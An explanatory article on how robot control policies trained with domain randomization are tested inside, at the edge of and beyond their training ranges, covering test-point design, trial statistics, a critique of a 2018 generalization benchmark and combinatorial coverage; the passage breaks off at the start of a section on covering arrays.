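# How Controllers Trained with Domain Randomization Behave Inside, at the Edge of and Beyond Their Training Ranges

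## Domain randomization and what a training range means

Domain randomization is a method of training robot controllers in simulation while repeatedly changing physical quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength. Each value is drawn at random from a range that an engineer set beforehand. The reasoning is that a controller that copes with thousands of slightly different simulated robots has a fair chance of coping with the real one, whose exact mass and friction nobody knows. The method is common. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), for example, varies friction and the bounciness of contacts during training, and adds random pushes and occasional losses of joint torque.

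Robots sometimes operate outside their training ranges, though, for example when a load is heavier or a floor is wetter than anyone planned for. Finding out what the controller does then takes testing, and describing the tests requires a few terms.

### Policies, episodes and scores

The learned controller, called a *policy*, is a function that takes the robot's observations (joint angles, body tilt, speed) and returns an action, such as a target angle for each motor. A *simulator* is a program that computes the robot's next state from its current state and action. Training runs in *episodes*, each of which starts with the robot in some initial pose and ends when the robot falls or a fixed number of time steps has passed. At every step the program computes a *reward*, a number that an engineer designed to be high when the robot does what it should. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over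 the episode, often with later rewards discounted slightly. Because starting poses and sensor noise differ between episodes, a policy is judged by its *expected return*, the average over many episodes.

The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches a stated goal. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) counted a simulated two-legged runner as successful if it walked 20 meters. They preferred this measure to return partly because a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its return, even when it still walks 20 meters, which matters when testing at different masses. The success rate is a coarse measure, though, because a robot that staggers for 20 meters scores the same as one that walks steadily.

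*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses *reality gap* for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and *performance gap* for the difference in one policy's return between them. The same distinction applies to training ranges. A payload outside the training range changes the physics, but how much performance a given policy loses has to be measured, and the loss may be close to zero.

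### The training objective

Call one randomized physical parameter a *factor*, and write μ for the list of values that all the factors take in one episode. Ordinary training maximizes expected return for a single μ. Domain randomization puts a probability distribution ρ in place of the single value and maximizes the average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,\mu)\big], \qquad J(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} \;\big|\; \pi, \mu\,\big]$$

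The return of an episode is the sum of the rewards r over its T steps. J(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π under physics μ, the average over many episodes with the same physics. The outer expectation averages J over the physics, and π* is the policy with the highest average. In practice, the program draws μ at the start of an episode, keeps it fixed until the end, adjusts the policy to raise the return, and draws again.

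The objective comes, in slightly different notation, from *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). Dynamics randomization changes masses, joint friction and contact forces, while visual randomization, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) explains, changes lighting, textures and backgrounds. Peng and colleagues' experiment is convenient to learn from because they published their ranges, though they were not the first to try dynamics randomization on a real robot.

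A robot arm had to push a puck across a table to a target. Training randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times the default), the mass of the puck (0.1 to 0.4 kg; the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg) and the time between actions. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. The same kind of policy trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. The improvement from adding randomization is far too large to be luck, but the difference between 67% and 89% is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

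They also retrained the memory policy with one factor at a time held fixed. A fixed factor has a training range of zero width, and a real robot will hardly ever match the chosen value exactly. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with segment masses fixed, to 48% with puck friction fixed, and to 29% with the time between actions fixed. So how much success dropped outside a range depended heavily on the factor.

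Peng and colleagues' abstract goes further, claiming adaptation to dynamics that "differ significantly" from those in training. The evidence for this on the real arm is weaker. The policy still succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of chips attached under the puck to make it slide more easily. But puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5 in training, and the paper gives no friction value for the packet, so the slippery puck may well have been inside the training range. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, cites the same experiment for a more modest claim, that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the variations in training, with no guarantee for arbitrary conditions.

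### Inside, edge, corner and outside

The *training range* of a factor is the interval from which the program drew its values. If the program draws each factor independently, the ranges together form a box, which is a rectangle when there are two factors. For example, a walking robot's policy might be trained with payloads of 0 to 3 kg and ground friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2, both drawn uniformly. Five test points for this robot illustrate the terms.

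| Payload | Friction | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 0.8 | Interpolation | Both factors are inside, though training almost surely never drew this exact pair |
| 3 kg | 0.8 | Edge case | One factor is at its limit |
| 3 kg | 0.4 | Corner case | Both factors are at their limits |
| 4 kg | 0.8 | Extrapolation, mixed case | Payload is outside and friction inside |
| 4 kg | 0.3 | Extrapolation | Both factors are outside |

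Edges and corners are part of the training box, but training covers them more thinly than the middle. The program drew payloads both above and below 1.5 kg, but none above the 3 kg limit, so a point on that edge has half as many training episodes nearby as a central point. The corner at 3 kg and friction 0.4 has a quarter as many, and with ten factors a corner has 1/1,024 as many. Corners also differ in difficulty. An unloaded robot on high-friction ground is at a corner of this box too, but it is an easy case.

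The shape of the distribution ρ matters as well as its limits. Peng and colleagues sampled masses and friction on a logarithmic scale, which favors small values. Puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5, and half of the draws fall below about 0.71. With uniform sampling, half would fall below 2.55. Two policies with the same stated range can therefore have had very different amounts of training near its upper end.

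Training sometimes covers only some combinations of the values within its ranges. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a policy that trains either with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. Friction of 0.5 together with gravity of 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. A tester who looked only at the two ranges would take that point for a corner of the training set, although training never combined low friction with low gravity.

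Papers define "extrapolation" differently, so their results are not always comparable. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term only when all test values lie outside the training limits, and treats combinations of inside and outside values as a separate case. The table uses a wider sense, in which at least one factor lies outside. Packer and colleagues report an "Extrapolation" score that is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from policies trained without randomization. The score therefore does not measure how a randomized policy performs outside its training range.

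### What the objective leaves open

The outer average in the objective can be written as an integral:

$$J(\pi) = \int \rho(\mu)\, J(\pi,\mu)\, d\mu$$

A payload of 4 kg is outside the training range, so ρ is zero there and the robot's behavior at that payload doesn't affect the training objective. Suppose policies A and B have equal return and both succeed in 96% of episodes averaged over the training ranges. With a 4 kg payload, A might still walk nine times out of ten while B falls on its first step. Both policies score the same on the training objective, and tests inside the training ranges wouldn't measure this difference.

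Training still shapes how the policy behaves just outside the range. The policy does not receive the payload as an input; it acts on joint angles and speeds. A robot with 3.1 kg on its back will usually pass through nearly the same angles and speeds as one with 3.0 kg, and training has shaped the policy's actions for those. Farther outside the range, the robot may reach postures that no training episode contained, and the training objective does not determine what the policy does in them.

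Averaging over episodes differently does not extend training beyond the training range either. EPOpt, a method that Packer and colleagues included in their comparison, trains only on the worst-scoring fraction of episodes (a tenth in their set-up, after a warm-up). This shifts training toward the harder parts of the range, but all the episodes still come from inside it.

Machine learning more generally has the same problem, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar scores on the training distribution. These predictors can behave differently on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points to experiments in which models trained from different random seeds performed alike on familiar data but varied widely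 on unfamiliar data. Neither paper is about robot policies, so the size of this variation in walking robots remains to be measured. Still, if a team retrains its policy with a new seed, the old policy's test results at 4 kg can't be assumed to hold for the new one, even if the two match everywhere inside the training range.

Engineers therefore try to make the ranges wide enough that the real world falls within the training distribution, which is how *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the method's aim. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, state the usual expectation that a policy will be able to perform if the randomization covers the true parameters. This expectation is reasonable, but the training objective does not guarantee it, because average performance can be high even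 when the policy fails in a small part of the range. In the running example, 1% of episodes combine the heaviest tenth of payloads with the slipperiest tenth of floors. A policy that fell in all of those episodes would lose one percentage point of average success.

### Two distinctions to keep in view

Here, a *fixed policy* chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it responds to the same observation in the same way whatever the payload. An *adaptive policy* infers the current physics from its recent observations and actions and adjusts its behavior to match. The memory policy of Peng and colleagues could do this. Both kinds of policy have training ranges, and the objective above gives no weight to performance outside them.

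The other distinction is between a factor outside its range and an effect that the simulator lacks. A tester can set the simulated payload to 4 kg, but can't test a battery whose voltage drops under load and with age if the simulator has no battery model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include one, and they list wear and heat among the other effects often left out. More generally, *World Models* (2026) notes that randomization varies parameters within a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions may be wrong. Some missing effects resemble a change in a factor. For example, a drop in battery voltage acts partly like a weaker motor, but the voltage drop depends on what the robot has just been doing, while a motor strength drawn once per episode stays constant throughout it.

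### Graceful or abrupt

When a factor leaves its range, performance can decline in two ways. In *graceful degradation*, it falls in small steps. The walking robot might succeed in 96% of episodes at 3 kg, 92% at 3.5 kg and 85% at 4 kg. In *abrupt degradation*, it falls from near its in-range level to almost nothing over a change that is small relative to the width of the range. The robot's success rate might drop from 95% at 3.2 kg to 4% at 3.4 kg, though the 0.2 kg difference is only a fifteenth of the 3 kg range. A policy's *failure boundary* is the set of parameter values at which it stops succeeding.

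Lee warns that a policy can fail abruptly when given a goal outside the region it trained on. Goals are commands rather than physical properties, so the warning applies to payload or friction only by analogy. How much a tester can infer from one good result outside the range depends on whether performance falls gradually or abruptly. Success at 3.5 kg is decent evidence about 3.7 kg if the loss is gradual, but if it is abrupt, the controller could still fail at 3.7 kg. Anyone who has to sign off a controller therefore needs to know which kind of loss to expect when a factor leaves its range, and whether anything can reveal it before the robot gets there.

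## Designing a test inside, at the edge of and beyond the range

A tester who wants to know how a controller loses performance outside its training range has to make several choices before running any trials, and running more trials later cannot make up for a bad choice. The steps below take these choices in order, using the same walking robot as before, whose policy was trained with payloads of 0 to 3 kg and ground friction of 0.4 to 1.2.

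### Record what training covered

A policy may train on a narrower range than its configuration file lists. Many training programs use a *curriculum*, which starts with easy physics and widens the ranges as the policy improves. If the file lists payloads up to 5 kg but the policy stopped improving when the curriculum had reached 3 kg, a test at 4 kg is extrapolation. A curriculum may also reach its limit so late that only the last few percent of episodes had heavy loads. The safest record is a log of the values drawn and the length of each episode, because a robot that falls after one second contributes far fewer time steps than one that walks for twenty.

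Some programs redraw a factor within an episode. A policy trained with constant friction in each episode may fall when it steps from concrete onto ice, even if both surfaces are inside its range. The record should therefore include how often each factor changed and which factors act together. For example, if motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 is multiplied by a battery factor between 0.9 and 1, effective strength ranges from 0.72 to 1.2. Training then covers an effective strength of 0.75, although that value looks like extrapolation to anyone who reads only the motor strength range.

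The same factor name can refer to different physical quantities in different papers. For example, two papers randomized friction for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that appears in many benchmarks. *EPOpt* (2016), which introduced the method of training on the worst-scoring episodes, randomized ground friction, along with torso mass, joint inertia and foot damping. Packer and colleagues randomized joint friction, along with the robot's motor power and density.

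### Choose the test points

Fresh random draws from inside the range are fine for measuring average performance, but after thousands of training episodes, each draw is close to values already used in training. For a stricter test of interpolation, the team can leave a gap in the training range, such as payloads from 1.2 to 1.6 kg, and then test only there. They have to choose the gap before training starts.

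The next tests are at the edges and corners of the range. The number of corners doubles with every added factor (the next section gives the counts). For a robot with many factors, it makes sense to start with the corners that look physically hardest, such as a heavy load with weak motors on a slippery floor.

Tests beyond the range should start by varying one factor at a time. The tester raises the payload to 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 kg while holding friction at 0.8, so that any change in performance can be attributed to the payload. But a policy that carries a load at this friction may fall with the same load on a more slippery floor. The same payloads therefore need a second pass with friction at 0.4, and perhaps a third with friction drawn at random from its range. Tests with every factor outside its range should come last. They are useful as stress tests, but the tester can't tell which factor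 caused a fall.

For a training range from *a* to *b*, the distance of a test value *x* outside it, as a fraction of the range's width, is

$$d = \frac{x-b}{b-a}\ \text{ if } x>b, \qquad d=\frac{a-x}{b-a}\ \text{ if } x<a$$

Measuring how far a test value lies outside the training range in widths of that range makes tests with different units and ranges easier to compare. A payload of 4 kg is a third of a width outside its range, and friction of 0.3 is an eighth of a width outside. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged runner with torso densities of 750 to 1,000 and tested it from 50 to 2,000, which is 2.8 widths below the range and 4 widths above it. Packer and colleagues trained the same kind of runner with densities of 750 to 1,250, so a density of 1,200 is inside their range but 0.8 widths above the 2020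 paper's range.

The distance outside the training range, as a fraction of the range's width, should use logarithms if training sampled the factor on a logarithmic scale. For Peng and colleagues' puck friction (0.1 to 5), a value of 10 is a full width outside in ordinary units but only 0.18 of a width in logarithmic ones. A third of a width in payload need not be as hard as a third of a width in friction, so a test report should list the distance for each factor, next to the value in physical units, and not add the distances up.

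### Keep the widened box out of the headline

A tempting shortcut is to widen every range a little, draw test cases at random from the larger box and call the result out-of-range performance. Suppose there are eight independent factors and the tester widens each range by 10%, adding 5% of the old width at each end. A uniform draw for one factor still falls in the old range with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. For all eight factors the probability is

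$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{8} = 1.1^{-8} \approx 0.47$$

In 47% of these "out-of-range" episodes, all eight factors are within their training ranges. In another 37%, exactly one factor is outside its range, by at most 5% of the range's width. All eight factors fall outside their ranges in about five episodes per billion.

A policy that succeeds in 96% of episodes inside the old box and 80% outside it would score 87% on this test, which shows only about half of the real drop. Widening the box further makes failures hard to trace to any one factor. If every range doubles in width, only one draw in 256 stays inside the old box, and the average draw has four factors outside at once. Random draws from a larger box are still useful if the tester groups them by which factors are outside and how far, and reports a separate score for each group.

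### Train a reference policy

If the robot falls every time with 6 kg on its back, the randomized policy may have failed to generalize, or the motors may be too weak for any policy to keep the robot walking with that load. A reference policy trained at 6 kg helps distinguish these cases. If the robot walks under the reference policy but falls under the randomized one, the task is possible and the randomized policy failed to generalize.

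If both fall, the task may still be possible, because the reference policy may have trained badly. Packer and colleagues used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, on tasks that included holding a pendulum upright. With the same small network and the default physics in both training and testing, A2C succeeded in every episode and PPO in none. A tester with only the PPO policy for reference might have concluded that no policy could balance this pendulum.

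*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) reports a milder form of the same problem. It compared policies that have memory with "oracle" policies, which receive the hidden physics as an input and ought to do at least as well. The oracles often did worse. The paper attributes this to training them with the same settings as the memory policies instead of tuning them separately. A reference policy needs its own tuning, and if it still fails, it is worth calculating by hand the torque needed to carry the load.

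Each reference policy requires a full training run, so few teams will train one for every test point. Reference policies are most informative at a point where the randomized policy has clearly failed and at one or two points leading up to it. One is also worth training where the randomized policy does surprisingly well, since some conditions outside the range are easier than those inside.

### Choose what to measure

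Success rate is easy to interpret, but it depends on a threshold. Packer and colleagues counted a simulated car as successful if it reached the top of a hill within 110 time steps. A car that arrives after 111 steps scores the same as one that never arrives. If a slightly heavier car takes two steps longer, the success rate could fall from 100% to zero while the driving hardly changes. Before calling a loss of performance abrupt, a tester should look at the underlying measurement, in this case the arrival time.

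Return avoids the threshold but combines several aspects of behavior in one number. In videos of the two-legged runner, Packer and colleagues noticed that policies trained on more varied physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. This gait was slower but seemed to resist falls better. If the reward depended on speed, the slower gait would partly lower the return, although someone who mainly wants the robot to stay upright would welcome the change.

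For a robot that follows commands, *tracking error* (the difference between, say, commanded and actual speed) is often the most sensitive measure. It can rise well before the robot starts falling. But a robot that falls at once has very little time to accumulate error, so tracking error is only meaningful alongside the fall rate.

Comparing two policies can hide how well either one performs. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* plots the difference in reward between its method and a baseline at each density, averaged over 20 episodes. The method does better at most densities, especially low ones. These differences are useful for choosing a method, but a positive difference at a density of 2,000 doesn't mean that either policy runs well there.

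Reporting the worst cases separately from the average also helps. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* reported the average return over the worst 10% of test conditions. On a simulated cheetah with randomized density and friction, a policy with memory trained for average return did better on this measure than MRPO, a method designed to improve the worst cases. A tester therefore has to measure worst-case performance directly rather than infer it from the training objective.

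### Use several seeds

Seeds can matter inside the training range as well as outside it. Packer and colleagues repeated everything five times. On the pendulum, policies trained with PPO and EPOpt averaged a 77.3% success rate inside the training range, with a standard deviation of 38.9 points. Four runs at about 97% and one at zero would give almost exactly those figures, so probably no single run scored near 77%.

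How many training seeds a test needs depends on what the conclusion is about. If one particular network will go on the robot, the tester should focus on that network. If the conclusion is about a training recipe, or if the team will retrain before release, the number of seeds matters more than the number of episodes. Packer and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes per policy, which leaves a standard error of about 1.6 points on a success rate near 40%. But PPO's in-range success on Hopper varied between runs with a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so its average over five runs is uncertain by about 8 points, which ten times as many episodes would hardly have reduced.

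Five successes in five runs also don't rule out a high failure rate. If each run fails independently with the same probability, that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

### Set the number of trials

The same calculation gives the number of trials for a single policy. If the policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

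$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no further failures. A tester who discards that one failure as a glitch and reports 300 clean trials is claiming a bound of about 1% when the data support only about 1.6%.

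Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. Four successes in five trials look like 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. A policy that succeeds 28% of the time would get four or more successes in about one of every 40 five-trial tests, and a policy that succeeds 99.5% of the time would fail at least once about as often. Five trials can therefore show little more than that a controller's success rate in the tested condition isn't close to zero.

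The bound applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. The policy in the earlier example falls only when a payload in the heaviest tenth coincides with a floor in the slipperiest tenth. On average, three of 300 random draws will come from that region, and there is a 5% chance that none will. A tester who cares about that region should run trials there on purpose.

Detecting a small drop in success between two test points takes many episodes. A tester needs about 140 at each point for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85%, while a drop from 95% to 4% is obvious after 20. On a fixed budget, 15 payloads with 20 episodes each are a better first pass for telling graceful from abrupt degradation than three payloads with 100 each, because widely spaced points can miss how steep a fall is. The tester can then add episodes where the success curve bends.

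The more points a test covers, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. If a policy's true success rate is 95% at each of 20 points and the tester runs 20 episodes at each, there is a 79% chance that at least one point will show 85% or less. The worst result in a table is therefore partly due to bad luck, and that point needs a second set of episodes before anyone tries to explain it. Trials must also be independent. In a deterministic simulator, 300 runs with the same seed and the same physics are identical, so they count as one trial.

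### An early benchmark: Packer and colleagues

Packer and colleagues' 2018 study shows how these choices affect a result. It compared several training methods under one protocol, when most papers on the subject used their own tasks and tests. In four of its six simulated tasks, the policy balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), drives a car up a hill (MountainCar), swings up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) or holds a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). The other two are Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah.

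Every task came in three versions. Version D fixed two or three factors at their default values. Version R drew each factor uniformly from a range around its default at the start of each episode. On Hopper, the ranges were 0.60 to 0.90 for motor power (default 0.75), 750 to 1,250 for density (default 1,000) and 0.5 to 1.1 for joint friction (default 0.8). Version E drew every factor from two intervals, one below and one above R's range. For example, a pendulum's length was between 0.75 and 1.25 in R, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in E.

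They trained on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested on all three. They chose learning rates and other settings by success on the version used for training, so results from outside the range did not influence the tuning. "Default" is the success rate after training and testing on D, and "Interpolation" is the rate after training and testing on R. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean, introduced earlier, of the rates for training on D and testing on R, training on D and testing on E, and training on R and testing on E. The table gives the three scores in that order, in percent, for policies without memory.

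| Task | PPO | A2C | PPO with EPOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 / 100 / 86.2 | 100 / 100 / 93.6 | 100 / 99.5 / 73.6 |
| MountainCar | 100 / 84.1 / 90.2 | 79.8 / 84.1 / 89.7 | 74.4 / 84.9 / 87.4 |
| Acrobot | 87.2 / 72.8 / 64.9 | 88.5 / 72.9 / 66.6 | 79.6 / 69.2 / 65.1 |
| Pendulum | 0 / 31.8 / 0 | 100 / 99.9 / 90.3 | 100 / 77.3 / 54.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 / 95.0 / 38.5 | 85.1 / 92.0 / 40.5 | 99.8 / 99.3 / 53.4 |
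| Hopper | 85.5 / 39.7 / 10.4 | 15.5 / 11.0 / 1.6 | 58.6 / 80.8 / 21.4 |
| Average | 78.2 / 70.6 / 48.4 | 78.1 / 76.6 / 63.7 | 85.4 / 85.2 / 59.3 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that extrapolation is harder than interpolation, and that ordinary training on varied physics already produces controllers that interpolate fairly well. The results in the table fit the first claim in five of the six tasks for both PPO and A2C. Nearly all of the gap between the average extrapolation scores of A2C and PPO (63.7% and 48.4%) comes from Pendulum, where PPO scored zero. Without Pendulum, the averages are 58.4% and 58.0%.

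EPOpt raised PPO's in-range success on Hopper from 39.7% to 80.8%. It also raised the "Extrapolation" score there from 10.4% to 21.4%, which the paper calls a significant improvement. With five runs and standard deviations of 6.8 and 16.6 points, however, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The training budget also left EPOpt's selection rule little opportunity to affect the results. EPOpt used every episode for the first 10,000 and then only the worst tenth of each batch, so the rule selected only about 500 episodes in all. Combined with A2C, EPOpt mostly failed to learn, averaging 2.5% even on the default physics.

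The study also included RL², a method for training adaptive policies. An RL² policy has a memory that takes in past observations, actions and rewards, and here the memory carried over from one episode to a second one with the same physics. The averages were 45.8%, 46.3% and 33.5% with A2C, and 22.2%, 29.9% and 21.4% with PPO. These poor results mainly reflect the training. PPO with a memory network but without RL² reached only 26.5% on the default physics, so the networks probably needed more than 15,000 episodes. RL² with A2C did learn Pendulum, scoring 100%, 99.8% and 81.8%, close to ordinary A2C.

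### What the "Extrapolation" score leaves out

The most relevant number for someone testing a randomized controller is the success rate after training on R and testing on E. Packer and colleagues measured this rate but don't report it separately in the main results or the supplement. It can't be recovered from the geometric mean alone, which combines it with the success rates of policies trained on D and tested on R and E. For example, PPO's geometric mean on Hopper was 10.4%. With hypothetical success rates of 20% on R and 2% on E for policies trained on D, the randomized policies would have succeeded about 28% of the time on E. If the policies trained on D had instead succeeded 10% of the time on E, the randomized policies' rate there would have been about 6%.

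A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. PPO never learned Pendulum on version D, so its "Extrapolation" score for that task had to be zero however well the randomized policies did. Those policies averaged 31.8% success in range, with a standard deviation of 40 points, so at least one run must have learned something. The published scores don't show how those policies did on version E.

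The score does give a lower limit on the success rate for training on R and testing on E. Since no success rate exceeds 100%, this rate must be at least the cube of the geometric mean. For A2C, the limit is 82% on CartPole and 74% on Pendulum, so randomized policies on these two simple tasks usually succeeded with every factor outside its range. For PPO, the limits are 6% on HalfCheetah and 0.1% on Hopper, which are too low to show how well randomized policies worked on these walking robots.

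Version E is also an unusual sample of conditions outside R, because it puts every factor outside its range at once. It contains no mixed cases, in which some factors are inside their ranges and others are outside. On Acrobot, each of three factors varies from 0.75 to 1.25 in R, and from 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E. R and E each fill an eighth of the full box from 0.5 to 1.5. The other three-quarters is mixed cases, which neither version tests. A real robot that carries too much weight on an ordinary floor is a mixed case.

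Packer and colleagues set the ranges by hand so that a PPO policy trained on D would struggle at the corners of R and fail completely at the outermost corners of E. Some decline from R to E was therefore built into the benchmark, and the size of that decline shouldn't be read as a general estimate of how much performance drops outside a training range.

The decline can even reverse, as it did in MountainCar, where both PPO and A2C scored higher on "Extrapolation" than on "Interpolation". Packer and colleagues suspected that E contained many easy settings, and a map of the scores supported this, as do the ranges themselves. The push of the engine lies between 0.0005 and 0.005 in R. In E it lies either between 0.0001 and 0.0005 or between 0.005 and 0.01, so about 93% of uniform draws from E give a stronger push than any in R. Most of the cars in E are heavier too, but the stronger push evidently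 matters more. A high score for a reference policy trained on E would have suggested that the task itself had become easier. The nine combinations included training and testing on E, but the published tables omit that result.

### Later repetitions

Hopper episodes last at most 1,000 time steps, so 15,000 episodes come to at most 15 million steps. A simulator that runs 4,096 robots in parallel reaches that total after about 3,700 steps per robot. Some of the weak results from 2018, especially those of the memory policies, may therefore be due more to short training than to any real limit.

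*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* repeated part of the study, on Hopper and HalfCheetah only, with a newer training algorithm and a carefully tuned memory network. On Hopper, its policy matched PPO with EPOpt inside the range and did better outside it. Its out-of-range success rate was 29%, which rose to 42% when the network was trained on sequences of 5 time steps instead of 64. The EPOpt figures came from Packer and colleagues' tables, where "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean. The newer paper describes its own extrapolation test as training on one set of physics and testing on another that doesn't overlap, so the comparison is reliable only if both papers calculated the score the same way.

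AIhub's *recurrent model free rl can be a strong baseline for many pomdps* (2022), a short summary of the work, takes the result as a sign that the network's ability to infer the physics carries over to new conditions. That may be right, but the better score with shorter sequences counts slightly against it, because five time steps contain much less evidence about the physics than 64. The repetition does establish that the failure of memory policies in 2018 was not inherent to them.

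It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full study, with all six tasks, at today's training scale, but later work has made the split between training and test conditions more explicit. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) defines one distribution of physics for training and another for evaluation. Later benchmarks of this kind score interpolation, mixed cases and extrapolation separately.

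## How many factors and combinations can be covered

Packer and colleagues randomized only two or three factors per task, few enough that thousands of training episodes reach every part of the combined training ranges. Training a controller for a real robot usually involves more. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a four-legged robot while varying 17 numbers: the strength of each of its 12 motors, the mass and position of a payload (three numbers), ground friction and terrain height. Training ran for 1.2 billion time steps, with a 0.004 probability of redrawing the physics at each step, or about 4.8 million draws in total.

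This section uses a slightly simplified version of their robot as its worked example. The calculations assume 5 million draws, with all 17 factors independent and uniform over their full ranges from the start. In the actual training, the payload, friction and motor strength settings became harder gradually, and the terrain height depended on where the robot walked, so the real coverage was probably somewhat lower than the figures below.

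### Edges are common and corners are rare

Let the outer tenth of a range be its lowest 5% and its highest 5% together. A uniform draw misses the outer tenth with probability 0.9. If *d* factors are independent, a draw misses all *d* outer tenths with probability 0.9 to the power *d*, so

$$P(\text{at least one in its outer tenth}) = 1 - 0.9^{d}, \qquad P(\text{all in their outer tenths}) = 0.1^{d}$$

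| Factors | Corners of the box | At least one in its outer tenth | All in their outer tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 65% | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 17 | 131,072 | 83% | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

When 17 factors are randomized, an average of 1.7 per draw fall in the outermost tenth of their ranges. In the most extreme of 5 million draws, ten factors probably do. Training therefore constantly includes edge values of individual factors, but almost never a draw with all 17 factors near their limits at once.

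Training samples corners that involve only two factors much more often than full corners. One draw in 400 combines the heaviest 5% of payloads with the slipperiest 5% of floors, which is 12,500 draws in this training run. Some methods that widen the ranges automatically also hold one factor at a time at its limit, which adds edge cases but hardly any full corners.

Testing every corner is possible for a moderate number of factors. With ten factors, running 20 episodes of 1,000 steps at each corner takes about 20 million steps, under 2% of the steps in this training run. With 17 factors, the same test takes 2.6 billion steps, more than twice as many as the training.

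### What 5 million random draws reach

If a tester divides each of the 17 ranges into five equal intervals, the box has 5¹⁷ cells, or about 7.6 × 10¹¹. Even if no two draws fell into the same cell, 5 million draws would reach only 0.0007% of them. Kumar and colleagues' training took about a day, and visiting every cell once at the same speed would take more than 400 years.

A failure rarely requires exact values of all 17 factors. If the robot falls whenever a heavy load coincides with a slippery floor, training only has to include that pair, whatever the values of the other 15 factors. A *t-way combination* fixes the levels of *t* chosen factors and leaves the rest free.

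The chance that training includes a given t-way combination follows in three steps. With *v* levels per factor, a random draw has the right level for one factor with probability 1/*v*, and for all *t* factors with probability *v*⁻ᵗ. It therefore misses the combination with probability 1 − *v*⁻ᵗ. All *N* draws miss it with probability (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$C = 1-\left(1-v^{-t}\right)^{N} \approx 1 - e^{-N/v^{t}}$$

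Every t-way combination has the same chance, so C is also the expected share of all t-way combinations that training reaches at least once.

| t | Average draws per combination | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 100% |
| 8 | 12.8 | 99.9997% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 17 | 0.000007 | 0.0007% |

The draws reach almost none of the cells, but they cover nearly every 8-way combination and about 40% of the 10-way ones. They can do this because each draw contains 24,310 different 8-way combinations, one for each way of choosing 8 of the 17 factors.

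Coverage depends on how finely the tester divides the ranges. With ten levels instead of five, the same draws reach 99% of 6-way combinations but only 39% of 7-way ones. Each draw also adds only a little training. With a redraw probability of 0.004 per step, one set of physics parameters lasts about 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds of walking, so an average 8-way combination at five levels gets about half a minute in total.

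The formula also assumes that the draws are independent of each other and that the factors are independent within each draw. Even if the second assumption holds in training, the factors may be linked in reality. A drained battery, for example, weakens all 12 motors at once. Each motor is in its weakest fifth in about a million of the 5 million draws, but the chance that at least one draw puts all 12 there is about 2%. An engineer who expects weak batteries should add a factor that scales all the motor strengths together.

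### Covering every pair with a few tests

Random draws are quick to test in a simulator, but each test on a real robot takes time and sometimes damages hardware. A *covering array* is a small set of tests that contains every t-way combination of the chosen levels at least once.

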